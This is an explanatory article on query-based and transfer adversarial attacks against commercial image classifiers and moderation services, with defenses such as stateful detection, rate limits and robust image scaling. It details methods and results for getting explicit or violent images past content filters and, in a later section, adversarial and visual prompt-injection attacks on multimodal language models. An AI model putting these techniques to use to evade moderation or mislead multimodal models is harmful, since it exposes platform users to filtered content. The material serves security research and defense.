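# Attacks on deployed machine-learning APIs and defenses against query-based attacks

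## What an attacker can learn by querying a deployed classifier

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that sorts images into a fixed set of categories. Companies use classifiers to label photographs and to detect nudity or violence in uploads. Many of these models run on the company's own servers, and outsiders send them images and receive answers through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The model's weights, the millions of numbers set during training that determine its answers, stay on the server.

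Researchers have known since the early 2010s that a small, deliberately chosen change to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. An attacker who has the model's weights (white-box access) can calculate such a change directly, but one who can only send inputs and read outputs (black-box access) has to infer it from the outputs. A query-based attack does this by sending many inputs and using each output to choose the next input. Similar attacks exist for text filters and other classifiers, but most of the research concerns images.

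### The path of one image

A request to SafeSearch, Google's detector for explicit content, contains either the image file encoded as text or a web address for the file, according to Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)*. The request also carries credentials for a registered project, so Google can tell which customer sent it.

The server decodes the file into a grid of pixels, each with red, green and blue values, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. It often then resizes the image, because most networks accept only one input size. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) notes that VGG19 and ResNet, two standard image classifiers, need 224×224 pixels. Google Cloud's *Supported image formats and dimensions* recommends 640×480 pixels for SafeSearch images. If a service shrinks the image, the attacker's change has to survive the shrinking, because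 the model receives only the small copy.

The model gives an image a score for each category, and a threshold turns the scores into a decision. By default, Amazon's moderation service returns only labels with a confidence of at least 50 percent, according to AWS's *API ModerationLabel*. SafeSearch rates each of five categories (adult, spoof, medical, violence and racy) with a phrase from "very unlikely" to "very likely" rather than a number.

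What an attacker learns, and whether they risk a penalty, depends on how they access the classifier. A developer who pays for SafeSearch receives its output and can study it freely. A user of a social network that filters uploads may learn only whether the image was posted. If the filter puts the image in a forbidden class, the upload counts as a flagged query, and the network may throttle, suspend or close the account.

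### How small a change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition for images with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the model classifies an image x correctly, then x̂ is an adversarial example for x if it is a valid image, lies within a chosen distance ε of x, and receives the model's highest score for a different class.

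That distance is the perturbation size, usually measured in one of two ways. L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel value. A bound of 0.05, common in the experiments below, lets every value change by about 13 of the 255 brightness steps. L2 is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so an L2 distance of 5 is about 3 brightness steps per value if the change is spread evenly, but an attack may concentrate it in one corner. Both measures are rough substitutes for whether a person would notice or care about the change. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter may accept a much larger change if the picture is still recognisable.

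An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to make it output one particular class, which is much harder.

### What the answer gives away

Services differ in how much of the model's output they return. If a service returns a score for every class, an attacker can make a tiny change to an input and see whether it helped and by how much. Even a shift from 0.912 to 0.911 is useful.

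Top-k responses give scores only for the k highest-scoring classes. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, describes this as the most common format among real APIs, partly because users don't want tens of thousands of near-zero scores. Google Cloud's label detection, for example, returns ten results by default. The missing scores hinder targeted attacks most, because the attacker can't see the target class's score until that class enters the top k. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by starting with a photograph of the target class and changing it step by step towards the image they wanted to disguise. The method also worked on Google Cloud Vision.

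When a classifier returns only a label, almost every small change to an image leaves the label the same, so almost every query gives the attacker no new information. The exception is an image already near the decision boundary, where the model's answer switches from one class to another. SafeSearch's five phrases are a coarse score that gives more information than a single label but less than a numerical score, since a small change is visible only if it crosses one of the four boundaries between phrases.

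Early results suggested that hiding scores greatly increases the number of queries an attacker needs. Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks with an L-infinity bound of 0.05 on a classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They needed a median of 49,624 queries when they saw the top class and its score, and 2.7 million when they saw only the top label. Later algorithms closed much of that gap. Suya and colleagues built a better attack for services that return the top class and its score, but an existing label-only attack called SignFlip still beat it most of the time. An attacker can always ignore a score, so this result can only mean that attacks using answers with only the top classes and their scores were underdeveloped. Query counts should also be interpreted cautiously, because they depend on the algorithm as much as on the API.

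### Building an attack out of answers

Most query-based attacks combine the same few operations: estimating a gradient, taking a step, and locating the decision boundary.

Let f(x) be the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The attacker wants f below zero. The gradient of f gives the rate at which f changes as each pixel value increases. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute it in one pass through the network. Without the weights, the obvious method is to change one pixel value at a time slightly and measure the effect on the score. At two queries per value, a single gradient for a 299×299 colour image takes 536,406 queries.

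Ilyas and colleagues instead used natural evolution strategies (NES), which nudge all the pixels at once in random directions. In the form that Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give, the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{f(x+\mu u_i)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u_i$$

where each u is a random direction, with every coordinate drawn from a normal distribution, and μ is a small number. Each direction counts in proportion to how much f rose along it.

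In a two-pixel example, the pixels have brightness 0.60 and 0.40, and the service's scores give f = 0.12. The attacker sets μ to 0.01 and tries the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1).

- At (0.61, 0.41) f is 0.13. The rise of 0.01, divided by μ, is 1, so this direction contributes 1 × (1, 1) = (1, 1).
- At (0.61, 0.39) f is 0.15. The rise of 0.03, divided by μ, is 3, and the contribution is 3 × (1, −1) = (3, −3).

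The average is (2, −1), so brightening the first pixel raises f at a rate of 2, and brightening the second lowers it at a rate of 1. The attacker therefore darkens the first by 0.05 and brightens the second by 0.05, which moves the input to (0.55, 0.45). There f should be about 0.12 − 0.10 − 0.05 = −0.03, which flips the class at an L-infinity distance of 0.05.

Those two directions were lucky. With (1, 1) and (1, 0.5), the average would have been about (1.25, 0.88), which has the wrong sign for the second pixel, and the same step would have lowered f only to 0.07. Such partial progress is typical. In a real image, a few dozen random directions cover a tiny part of the space, so each estimate is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels over many steps while the movement along the true gradient adds up. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per estimate, in pairs at x + μu and x − μu.

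In the L-infinity version of the step, the attacker uses only the sign of each entry in the estimate. The attacker moves every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers f, then clips any value that is more than ε from the original.

Locating the boundary matters most when the service returns only labels. The attacker starts with one image that gets the correct class and another that gets a wrong one, and queries the blend halfway between them. The boundary crosses the half whose two ends have different labels, so the attacker keeps that half and repeats. Ten queries narrow the crossing point to about a thousandth of the original interval. This turns a series of yes-or-no answers into a distance, which can shrink gradually as the attack improves. Ilyas and colleagues had used more queries to get a score from labels, sending 50 noisy copies of an image and averaging how highly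 the target class ranked among the returned labels. Each gradient estimate used 50 of these scores and so took about 2,500 queries, which largely explains the 2.7 million.

Random search does not use a gradient. Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted up or down by the full ε in every colour. It then picks a square at a random position, shifts the colours inside it to one extreme or the other, and queries the result. The attacker keeps the square if f has fallen, and otherwise discards it and tries another. The squares start at about 5 percent of the image's area and shrink on a fixed schedule. Against a ResNet-50 network, with ε at 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, the failure rate on 1,000 ImageNet images was 0.0 percent and the median attack took 11 queries. Against VGG-16 the median was 1, so the stripes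 alone were usually enough. These conditions are about the best possible for an attacker, because the classifier returns full scores and the attack is untargeted, so even mistaking one breed of terrier for another counts as success.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes an attack that needs only the model's predicted labels. In its untargeted form, the attack mixes noise into the original image until the label changes, then uses binary search to move back towards the original, stopping just before the image would be classified correctly again. It then sends about 100 slightly altered copies of this boundary image and assigns each alteration +1 if the model still misclassifies the copy and −1 if not. Averaging the alterations with these signs estimates the direction straight across the boundary, much as NES does with the model's scores. The attack steps in that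 direction, halving the step until the result is misclassified, and repeats the binary search towards the original. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the median L2 distance from the original was 9.75 after 1,000 queries, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. A distance of 0.84 is an average change of about half a brightness level per pixel value. For targeted attacks, the median distance was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries.

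### Transfer

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an adversarial example on a surrogate, a model whose weights the attacker holds, and then sends the finished image to the target in the hope that the target misclassifies it in the same way. Suya and colleagues say this works only if the surrogate's decision boundaries resemble the target's and the example exploits something more general than a quirk of the surrogate. A transfer attack may send the target only one query, but it is unreliable, especially when it aims for a specific wrong label. In an early test on the commercial Clarifai service, which Ilyas and colleagues cite, 18 percent of such targeted examples transferred. Hybrid attacks combine transfer with querying, for instance by starting a query-based search from a surrogate's example.

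### What the operator can see and change

Once a developer has released a model's weights, anyone can run it in private as often as they like. An attacker can sometimes do the same when the weights are secret. Suya and colleagues mention models that run on the attacker's own machine inside a secure enclave, a part of the hardware that hides the weights even from the machine's owner. Queries to such a model are still free and unobserved. When a model runs on a company's server, by contrast, the company handles every query.

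The operator of a deployed classifier can store past queries and look for sequences of near-copies of one image, a defense called stateful detection. Bisection and gradient estimation both produce such sequences, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that label-only attacks may need up to tens of thousands of these near-copies. The operator also knows which account sent each query. Google Cloud throttles customers who exceed their quota and accepts at most 16 images per ordinary request. A moderation system can suspend an account after a few flagged queries. This is a serious threat to label-only attackers, because half or more of the queries were flagged in the label-only attacks that Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr measured in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023).

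Operators can also change what the API returns. Google Cloud has deprecated a numeric confidence value for SafeSearch's adult category, leaving the verbal likelihood rating. Javeri and colleagues propose returning altered scores that keep the top label but push the attacker's gradient estimate in the wrong direction. Operators set the price as well. A fraction of a cent per image is a small expense for an ordinary customer, but it adds up for an attacker who needs 50,000 queries for one picture.

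All of these measures are vulnerable to adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defense by someone who knows or can infer how it works. Suppose the operator adds random noise to every score. NES compares scores that differ by very little, so the noise hides the differences and the standard attack fails. An adaptive attacker sends each query many times and averages the answers. If the noise is fresh each time, averaging a hundred answers cuts it to a tenth, and the attack works again with a hundred times as many queries. The defense then holds only against attackers who can't make that many queries.

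Researchers disagree about how much knowledge and access to grant the attacker when evaluating defenses. Evaluations commonly follow a standard set by Anish Athalye and colleagues, under which the attacker knows the defense and can query the model freely, and an artificial cap of a few thousand iterations is not meaningful. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) object that this standard isolates the model from the system around it, and that defenders therefore cannot exploit the most obvious weakness of these attacks, their visibility. They note that all 31 defenses against adversarial examples in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox either filter inputs or try to improve the model itself.

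A query limit that an API operator enforces is part of the system under attack, so it seems reasonable to include it when testing a defense. A cap on iterations is artificial when the attacker owns the computer. The operator still can't count on the attacker's ignorance, since someone who can query a service can also probe its defenses. A fair test of a deployed defense would let the attacker know how it works and count every query against the limit.

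## Attacks on commercial image-recognition services

Early attacks on commercial machine-learning services had fairly easy targets. In 2016 and 2017, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues fooled models on platforms run by Google, Amazon and MetaMind. Ilyas and colleagues point out that the Google platform was for customers who wanted to train a model on their own data, and that Papernot's group had trained theirs on small datasets such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Google Cloud Vision was a harder target because Google had trained it on large amounts of its own data and sold it ready to use, and outsiders knew nothing about the model. labsix's *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017), a short announcement by Ilyas and his co-authors, reported the first targeted attack on it. They posted their images so that readers could try them in Google's public demo, and published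 the full paper in 2018.

### The attack on Google Cloud Vision

Cloud Vision could return several thousand labels, and Google published no list of them. Each response contained at most ten, and the number varied by image. For a photograph of skiers, the service returned labels such as "skiing" and "ski" but nothing about dogs, so an attacker who wanted the label "dog" had no score for it to raise. The scores that did appear weren't probabilities, since they didn't add up to one, and nobody outside Google knew what their scale meant. Queries were also slow and cost money.

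The odd scores mattered least, because NES, the gradient estimator from the previous section, requires only a number that rises as the image becomes more like the target. The main obstacle was the missing dog score, so the attack starts from a photograph of a dog and turns it into the photograph of the skiers while keeping "dog" on the returned list throughout.

An allowance, ε, limits how far each pixel value may be from its value in the skiing photograph. In the group's laboratory experiments, it began at 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. A pixel with a value of 0.9 in the dog photograph and 0.2 in the skiing photograph would therefore start at 0.7. In each round, the attacker estimates the gradient of the dog score and takes a step to raise the score, staying within the allowance. If the response no longer includes "dog", the attacker halves the step and tries again. If the step becomes too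 small to be useful, the attacker undoes the last tightening of the allowance and makes later ones half as large. If the response still includes "dog", the attacker keeps the new image and tightens the allowance, at first by 0.001, which brings the image closer to the skiing photograph. The attack ends when the allowance has reached its goal and "dog" is the top label. With a goal of 0.1, the pixel in the example finishes no higher than 0.3.

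The attack by Ilyas and colleagues on Google Cloud Vision produced a picture that looks like the original photo of skiers but that the service labelled "dog". The L-infinity distance between the two images was 0.1, or about 26 of the 255 brightness steps, which is twice the usual laboratory bound. They reported one picture with one target and gave no query count for it. Their median of 49,624 queries comes from a classifier on their own machines, where the same algorithm succeeded on 93.6 percent of 1,000 images. The Google result proves that a targeted attack on such a service was possible, but it gives almost no evidence of how often one would work or how long it would take.

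### Noise, rotation and blended images

In 2019 two groups fooled several cloud image-recognition services without estimating a gradient. One group, Goodman and Wei (2019), took 100 ImageNet photographs of cats and sent edited copies to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, as reported in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*. The edits, which anyone could make with basic image software, were random noise, black and white specks on 1 to 4 percent of the pixel values, rotation by 45 to 180 degrees, and removal of some or all of the colour. An edit succeeded if the service's top label was no longer "cat". The random noise and the specks both succeeded almost every time on Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. Amazon still labelled more than half of the edited images correctly, and Goodman and Wei guess that it cleans up images before classifying them.

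They also blended each cat with a background picture full of fine detail:

$$\text{fused image} = \alpha \times \text{original} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{background}$$

With α between 0.1 and 0.2, nearly every fused image fooled all four services.

These rates overstate the attack's success. Microsoft's service correctly labelled only 58 of the 100 unedited cat images, so its failure rate apparently starts at 42 percent. When α is 0.2, the background supplies four fifths of the fused image. A service that names the background instead of the cat hasn't obviously made a mistake, even if a person can still make out the cat, as Goodman and Wei argue.

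Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, attacked the detectors for pornography, violence and politicians' faces that Baidu, Google, Alibaba, Amazon and Microsoft sold to websites. These targets were closer to a real attacker's interests. They collected 100 images for each category and kept those that a given detector recognised with reasonable confidence, which left 95 pornographic images for Baidu, 54 for Microsoft, and 30 violent images for Google. They counted an attack as successful only if it completely flipped the verdict, so a change from "very likely" to "likely" didn't qualify.

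Ordinary edits (noise, specks, brightening, conversion to grey or to pure black and white) defeated every detector on every image, but Li and colleagues increased the specks and brightness until the detector failed. At the brightest setting, they added 204 to every pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255, which leaves an image mostly white. The results for specks are more worrying, because covering a tenth of the pixels was enough to get every pornographic test image past Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Baidu and Alibaba failed only when more pixels were covered.

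Their other attacks altered fewer pixels and used the detector's output. A separate network on the attacker's computer first marked which pixels belonged to the person in the picture, since changes there had the most effect. In one attack, the attacker changed 50 of those pixels one at a time, queried each version, kept the ten changes that lowered the detector's score most, and repeated. Another painted over the whole person in the average background colour, then restored as many pixels as possible without triggering the detector. These attacks took at most a few thousand queries, which the free quotas covered. Li and colleagues put the success rate of these attacks above 90 percent, but in their own results the best of the three attacks exceeded that rate in only 3 of 11 combinations of service and category. On Alibaba's pornography detector, the three attacks succeeded 12, 19 and 36 percent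 of the time.

Most of these heavily edited pictures are too far from the original to meet the formal definition of an adversarial example. A fused image with α at 0.2 can differ from the original by up to 204 brightness steps in a single value, compared with 13 under the usual bound. Researchers find small distances useful because they guarantee that the right answer hasn't changed, but someone evading a content filter doesn't need that guarantee. Goodman and Wei cite an earlier study of illicit online promotions, in which visibly distorted images evaded explicit-content filters and kept their sexual appeal.

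It therefore seems right to count these edits as successful evasions when the content remains recognisable, but not as evidence about small perturbations. Both groups judged recognisability mainly with formulas that compare pixels and local structure, which is a weak test of whether a person would recognise the picture. The edits are also easier to defend against than a tailored perturbation. Goodman and Wei stopped the simple ones on their own model by using noise filters and adding rotated and grey images to the training data. They knew of no effective protection against image fusion.

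### What slows an attack on a live service

Most attack research uses a model on the researcher's own computer, where a graphics processor can process more than 100 queries a second. In *Distributed Black-box Attack*, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022) put the usual response time of a commercial service at 0.5 to 2 seconds. At that speed, 49,624 queries sent one after another would take between 7 and 28 hours, and the 2.7 million queries of the early label-only attack would take between two weeks and two months.

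Live services also round, compress or resize the image before classifying it, which can erase part of the attacker's change. Wu and colleagues list several published attacks that were tested without these steps or with pixel values that no real service would accept.

Attackers can compensate for slow responses by sending many queries at once. Large services spread incoming requests over many machines, so simultaneous queries needn't wait for each other. Wu and colleagues measured the effect on two commercial services. Google Cloud Vision answered one query in 0.45 seconds and 20 simultaneous queries in 1.12 seconds, about eight times faster per query. Imagga, a company that sells automatic image tagging, took 1.7 seconds for one query and 22 seconds for 20, only about 1.5 times faster per query. The gain evidently depends on how the operator has set up its servers.

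Query-based attacks are hard to run in parallel because each answer determines the next query. Wu and colleagues tried two ways to get around this. In horizontal distribution, the attacker works on many images at once and sends one query for each, which requires no change to the algorithm. In vertical distribution, the attacker sends a batch of queries about one image, so the algorithm has to be relaxed to choose several queries without waiting for each answer. For instance, the vertical version of Square Attack tests a batch of squares at once and adds all those that helped individually, assuming they will also help together.

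Horizontal distribution cut the total time by a factor of about five. Wu and colleagues ran these attacks on DeepAPI, a cloud service they had built from standard models, so only the timings above come from commercial systems. Even on DeepAPI, experiments on 100 images took 120 hours. With a limit of 1,000 queries, Square Attack and Bandits (which improves on NES by reusing earlier gradient estimates) both succeeded less often against DeepAPI than against the same models running locally, largely because DeepAPI resized the images.

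Rate limits restrict how much an attacker can speed up an attack by sending queries in parallel. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Azure Face allows 20 queries a minute on its free tier and 10 a second by default on paid tiers, while Amazon Rekognition allows 25 to 100 a second for common operations. At Azure's limits, an attack with 50,000 queries would take about 42 hours on the free tier and 83 minutes on a paid one. The limits are therefore only an inconvenience to a paying attacker, but they are much more restrictive for one who relies on free accounts or needs millions of queries.

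The operator can also replace the model at any time. A replacement during an attack would invalidate what the attacker has learned about the decision boundary, and a later one may stop a finished adversarial example from working. The 2018 and 2019 results may also be out of date, because the companies may have replaced those models many times since.

### Label-only attacks in 2026

The strongest recent attacks on live labelling services need very few queries, so most of these delays hardly matter. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that uses only the top label in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*. It shifts every pixel value up or down by the same amount, r, and searches for the pattern of shifts that changes the label at the smallest r.

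Earlier attacks of this kind began with a crude pattern, such as raising every value, and spent most of their queries improving it. Liu and colleagues instead build the starting pattern from the image's own statistics, which requires no queries. They divide the image into small blocks and describe each block as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, much as JPEG compression does. They then add random noise to each wave pattern, with more noise for patterns that vary more from block to block, and record only whether each pixel value went up or down. Against a ResNet-50, the resulting pattern changed the label at an average L-infinity distance of 0.078, compared with 0.363 for plain random noise, so the attack begins close to the usual bound of 0.05. It then reduces the distance by reversing groups of neighbouring values that share a direction and keeping the reversals that bring the boundary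 closer.

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet photographs with Imagga, Google Cloud Vision, Tencent and Baidu. At a bound of 0.05, the version that picks its block size for each image succeeded on 100 percent of images at Imagga and Google, 90 percent at Baidu and 75 percent at Tencent, averaging 19 or 20 queries. When the bound was doubled to 0.1, every rate was at least 97 percent and the average fell to 16 queries. The best earlier attack, ADBA, succeeded on 53 percent of images at Google and 33 percent at Tencent with the smaller bound. In a separate laboratory test, a randomized variant also evaded Blacklight, a well-known form of stateful detection.

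Twenty queries is far fewer than the tens of thousands used in 2018, but the two attacks had different goals. Ilyas and colleagues tried to get a picture of skiers labeled as a dog, whereas Liu and colleagues accepted any change in the top label and say their method isn't well suited to targeted attacks. The commercial services also took fewer queries to fool than a laboratory model. Against the ResNet-50, the same attack reached 100 percent success only with a limit of 3,000 queries, and it used 180 on average. This is probably because a tagging service has thousands of overlapping labels, so a small disturbance is enough to put a different but still reasonable label first. If so, the results exaggerate the damage. A content filter with two or three broad categories might be harder to fool, but these experiments didn't include one.

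Two studies from 2025 add weaker evidence. *DP-TRAE* reports a 92 percent success rate on Baidu's object-recognition service in a test of 50 images. Its attack computes a perturbation on a surrogate model, then refines it with a limited number of queries to the service. Many attempts succeeded before reaching the query limit. *GreedyPixel* describes attacks on Google Cloud Vision and Amazon Rekognition but provides only example images and no success rate.

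| Study | Live service | What the attacker saw | Images | Queries per image | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | Google Cloud Vision | Up to 10 labels with scores | 1 | Not given | 1 targeted example |
| Goodman and Wei | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Clarifai | Top label | 100 cats | 1 per edited copy | Noise: about 100%, but about 50% on Amazon; fusion: over 98% |
| Li and colleagues | Detectors from Baidu, Google, Alibaba, Amazon, Microsoft | Verdict, usually with a score | 30–95 per detector | Up to a few thousand | Ordinary edits: 100%; other attacks: 8–100% |
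| *DP-TRAE* | Baidu | Top 3 categories | 50 | Small fixed limit | 92% |
| *GreedyPixel* | Google, Amazon | Service's labels | A few examples | Limited | No rate |
| Liu and colleagues | Imagga, Google, Tencent, Baidu | Top label | 200 is the paper's usual sample | 19–20 on average | 75–100% |

The success rates in the table aren't comparable because the attacks' goals and permitted changes differ so much. The results from Ilyas and colleagues and from *GreedyPixel* are based on a handful of images, and some of Li and colleagues' percentages are based on about 30. Testing is limited partly because the services charge for queries. Liu and colleagues, for example, compared their method with only one rival on the live services because of the cost.

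### How visible the changes are

Researchers often describe perturbations within the 0.05 bound as imperceptible. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) tested this by showing 127 people clean images and adversarial examples from four attacks, all within that bound. Participants rated how altered each image looked, from 0 ("not altered") to 3 ("very much visible").

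Ratings varied widely between attacks. For SimBA-DCT, which adds smooth wave patterns to the image, 82 percent of ratings were 0 or 1. The share was 63 percent for ECLIPSE, the researchers' own attack, which blurs its gradient estimates. It was 27 percent for SimBA, which changes individual pixels, and 9 percent for Square Attack. More than half of the participants called the changes from SimBA and Square Attack very much visible. Images altered by the same L-infinity distance can look almost clean or obviously damaged, depending on how the attack arranges the changes.

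The participants knew that some pictures might be altered, so a moderator or a user scrolling past would probably notice less. Participants who had never heard of adversarial examples gave higher scores even to clean images. Most participants were young because the researchers recruited them through student mailing lists and social media. These limitations don't explain the large gaps between attacks, because the same people rated all four attacks.

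Like Square Attack, the 2026 method of Liu and colleagues changes every pixel value by the full amount allowed. They concede that its images look slightly worse than those from some rival methods, but they didn't test the images on viewers. Judging by the ratings for Square Attack, many people would probably notice the changes if they were looking for them.

Panebianco and colleagues also found that the least visible attack, SimBA-DCT, was the most fragile. When they saved adversarial examples as JPEG files, only 1.3 percent of the SimBA-DCT images lost less than 0.05 of the model's confidence in the wrong class, compared with 15 percent for Square Attack and 19 percent for ECLIPSE. These images had a looser bound of 0.1, and the attacks targeted a laboratory model, trying to make it classify cats as dogs. ECLIPSE also needed a median of 8,125 queries. An attacker who wants a subtle change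 that survives an upload may therefore have to pay for many more than 20 queries.

### Multimodal models

Companies can now also use multimodal models to describe images. These are general-purpose language models, such as GPT, Gemini and Claude, that accept images as well as text. They answer in free text, so an attacker has no fixed list of labels and usually no score to guide the attack. Most recent attacks on them are transfer attacks that use openly available models as surrogates. For a targeted attack, researchers measure success by how closely the model's description matches the one the attacker wanted.

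*Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports targeted success rates of 81 percent on GPT-4o and 79 percent on Gemini-2.5 in image captioning, under the looser of two criteria. Claude-4.5 was the hardest to fool. An untargeted attack only has to make the caption stop matching the image. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) raised the success rate of such attacks from 53 to 68 percent on Claude-3.5 and from 59 to 67 percent on GPT-4o, using a single open model as the surrogate. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) has the broadest test, covering 24 multimodal models, 10 of them frontier commercial systems, and reports a higher average success rate than earlier methods.

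Newer models resist older attacks better. In *DarkLLM* (2026), the existing method M-Attack succeeded on 65 percent of images against GPT-4o but 34 percent against GPT-5-mini, and on 53 percent against Gemini-2.5-Flash but 42 percent against Gemini-3-Flash. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection* reports a similar drop for another method, FOA-Attack, from 41 percent on GPT-4o to 23 percent on GPT-5. But attacks are improving too, and the new attack in that paper beat FOA-Attack on GPT-5 by 46 percentage points when the task was to answer questions about an image.

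## Attacks on image resizing and other preprocessing

Many image services shrink an upload before the model classifies it, and an attacker can exploit this step. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker makes a large image that looks like a sheep to a person but becomes a picture of a wolf when shrunk to the model's input size. The model labels it "wolf", which is correct for the image it received, so a more robust model would not help.

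### How one picture can hide another

The simplest way to shrink an image is nearest-neighbour scaling, which copies some of the pixels and ignores the rest. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017), an early description of the attack, gives the example of a 4×4 image shrunk to 2×2. The output contains four of the sixteen pixels, so the attacker can put anything in the other twelve.

With nearest-neighbour scaling, a smaller share of the pixels reaches the model as the upload gets larger. If a service shrinks a 1024×1024 image to 224×224, each side shrinks by a factor of about 4.57, known as the scaling ratio, and the scaler copies 50,176 of the 1,048,576 pixels, or 4.8 percent. An attacker who writes a small picture of a wolf into those scattered pixels controls everything the model receives while leaving the other 95.2 percent of the image unchanged.

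Bilinear and bicubic scaling, the other common methods, compute each output pixel as a weighted average of several neighbouring source pixels, so the attacker has to work out which combination of changes gives the right average. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, treat this as an optimization problem. Given a source image S and a small target image T, the attacker looks for the smallest change D that makes S shrink to something close to T:

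$$\min_D \|D\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\text{scale}(S+D)-T\|_\infty \le 255\,\varepsilon$$

Every value of S + D must also stay between 0 and 255. Xiao and colleagues set ε to 0.01, so each value in the shrunken image had to be within about 2.5 brightness steps of the target.

Suppose one output pixel is 0.75a + 0.25b, where a and b are source pixels with a brightness of 200, and the attacker wants the output to be 100. Lowering both pixels by 100 would work, but the smallest L2 change lowers a by 120 and b by 40, which also gives 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 160 = 100. This solution puts most of the change into the pixels with the most weight.

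A real image has too many pixels for the attacker to solve for all of them at once. Common libraries scale an image in one direction and then the other, and each pass is a matrix multiplication, so the attacker can solve a small problem for each column and then for each row. The libraries are open source, and the attacker can recover the matrices by scaling a suitable test image.

The attack can't hide a picture in an upload that is only slightly larger than the model's input, because there are too few spare pixels. It also leaves visible dark dots when it hides a black picture in a white one.

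### Tests on four commercial services

An attacker on a live service also has to discover the model's input size and scaling method. Xiao and colleagues did this with probe images, each a large white picture with four small animals hidden in it. Each animal would appear only under one combination of size and method, so a label such as "zebra" revealed which combination the service used. They considered 100 input sizes, two software libraries and three scaling methods, which makes 600 combinations. Each probe tested four of these, so covering them all would take 150 queries.

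Researchers inferred that Microsoft Azure shrank images to 227×227 pixels, Baidu to 256×256, and Tencent and Alibaba's Aliyun to 224×224. They then hid the same picture of a sheep in 935 photographs from 17 unrelated categories. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the top label for every photograph. Azure returned several kinds of description, but it tagged more than 60 percent of the images "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed the problem and began fixing it, while Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions with the researchers.

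These success rates are very high for an attack that needs no queries about the individual image. But the test measured only the services' answers, and the attack is of little use if a person can also see the sheep.

### Safer ways to shrink an image

*Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) explains the attack with signal processing. Shrinking an image means sampling it at regular intervals. According to the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, samples capture a pattern faithfully only if there are at least two for each cycle of its finest detail. With fewer samples, fine detail can show up as a false coarse pattern, an effect called aliasing. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker causes aliasing deliberately by adding fine detail at exactly the spacing of the samples.

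Scaling algorithms usually guard against aliasing by averaging over a window of source pixels around each sampling point. If the window is σ pixels wide and the scaling ratio is β, at most σ²/β² of a square image's pixels contribute to the output. Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three widely used libraries and found that many of the windows had a fixed width regardless of image size. The shares below are calculated with their formula for the 1024×1024 example.

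| Scaling method | Window width in OpenCV and TensorFlow | Share of source pixels read | Window width in Pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 4.8% | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | At most 19% | 2 × scaling ratio |
| Bicubic | 4 | At most 77% | 4 × scaling ratio |
| Area | Equal to scaling ratio | 100% | Equal to scaling ratio |

They showed attack images to 36 people and asked which objects were visible. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, most participants missed the hidden picture once the scaling ratio exceeded 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, participants always spotted it, because the attacker had to alter so much of the image. This casts some doubt on the commercial tests by Xiao and colleagues. Their 800×600 photographs had scaling ratios of only 2.3 to 3.6, so some of the hidden pictures may have been easy to see.

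Area scaling, which gives every pixel in the window equal weight, is the simplest fix. Quiring and colleagues designed two adaptive attacks on it, one that changed every pixel slightly and one that changed as few pixels as possible. Both always produced the target class, but they largely overwrote the source image. The second typically had to change about half of the pixels. Even when the attacker chose the source image that best suited the target image, the target image remained visible.

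Robust scaling still lets traces of the attack into the small image, and these can make the model predict a wrong label, though not the one the attacker chose. Quiring and colleagues therefore also tried repairing the image before scaling it. Their median filter replaces each pixel that the scaling method will read with the median of its neighbours, excluding any that will also be read. This restored the original prediction for at least 99.6 percent of attack images and changed about 1 percent of predictions for ordinary ones. A faster version uses a random neighbour instead of the median, but it kept the original prediction for only 89 to 98 percent of ordinary images. An adaptive attacker could beat the median filter only by changing around 40 percent of the pixels in each window, and changing 20 percent already left clear traces.

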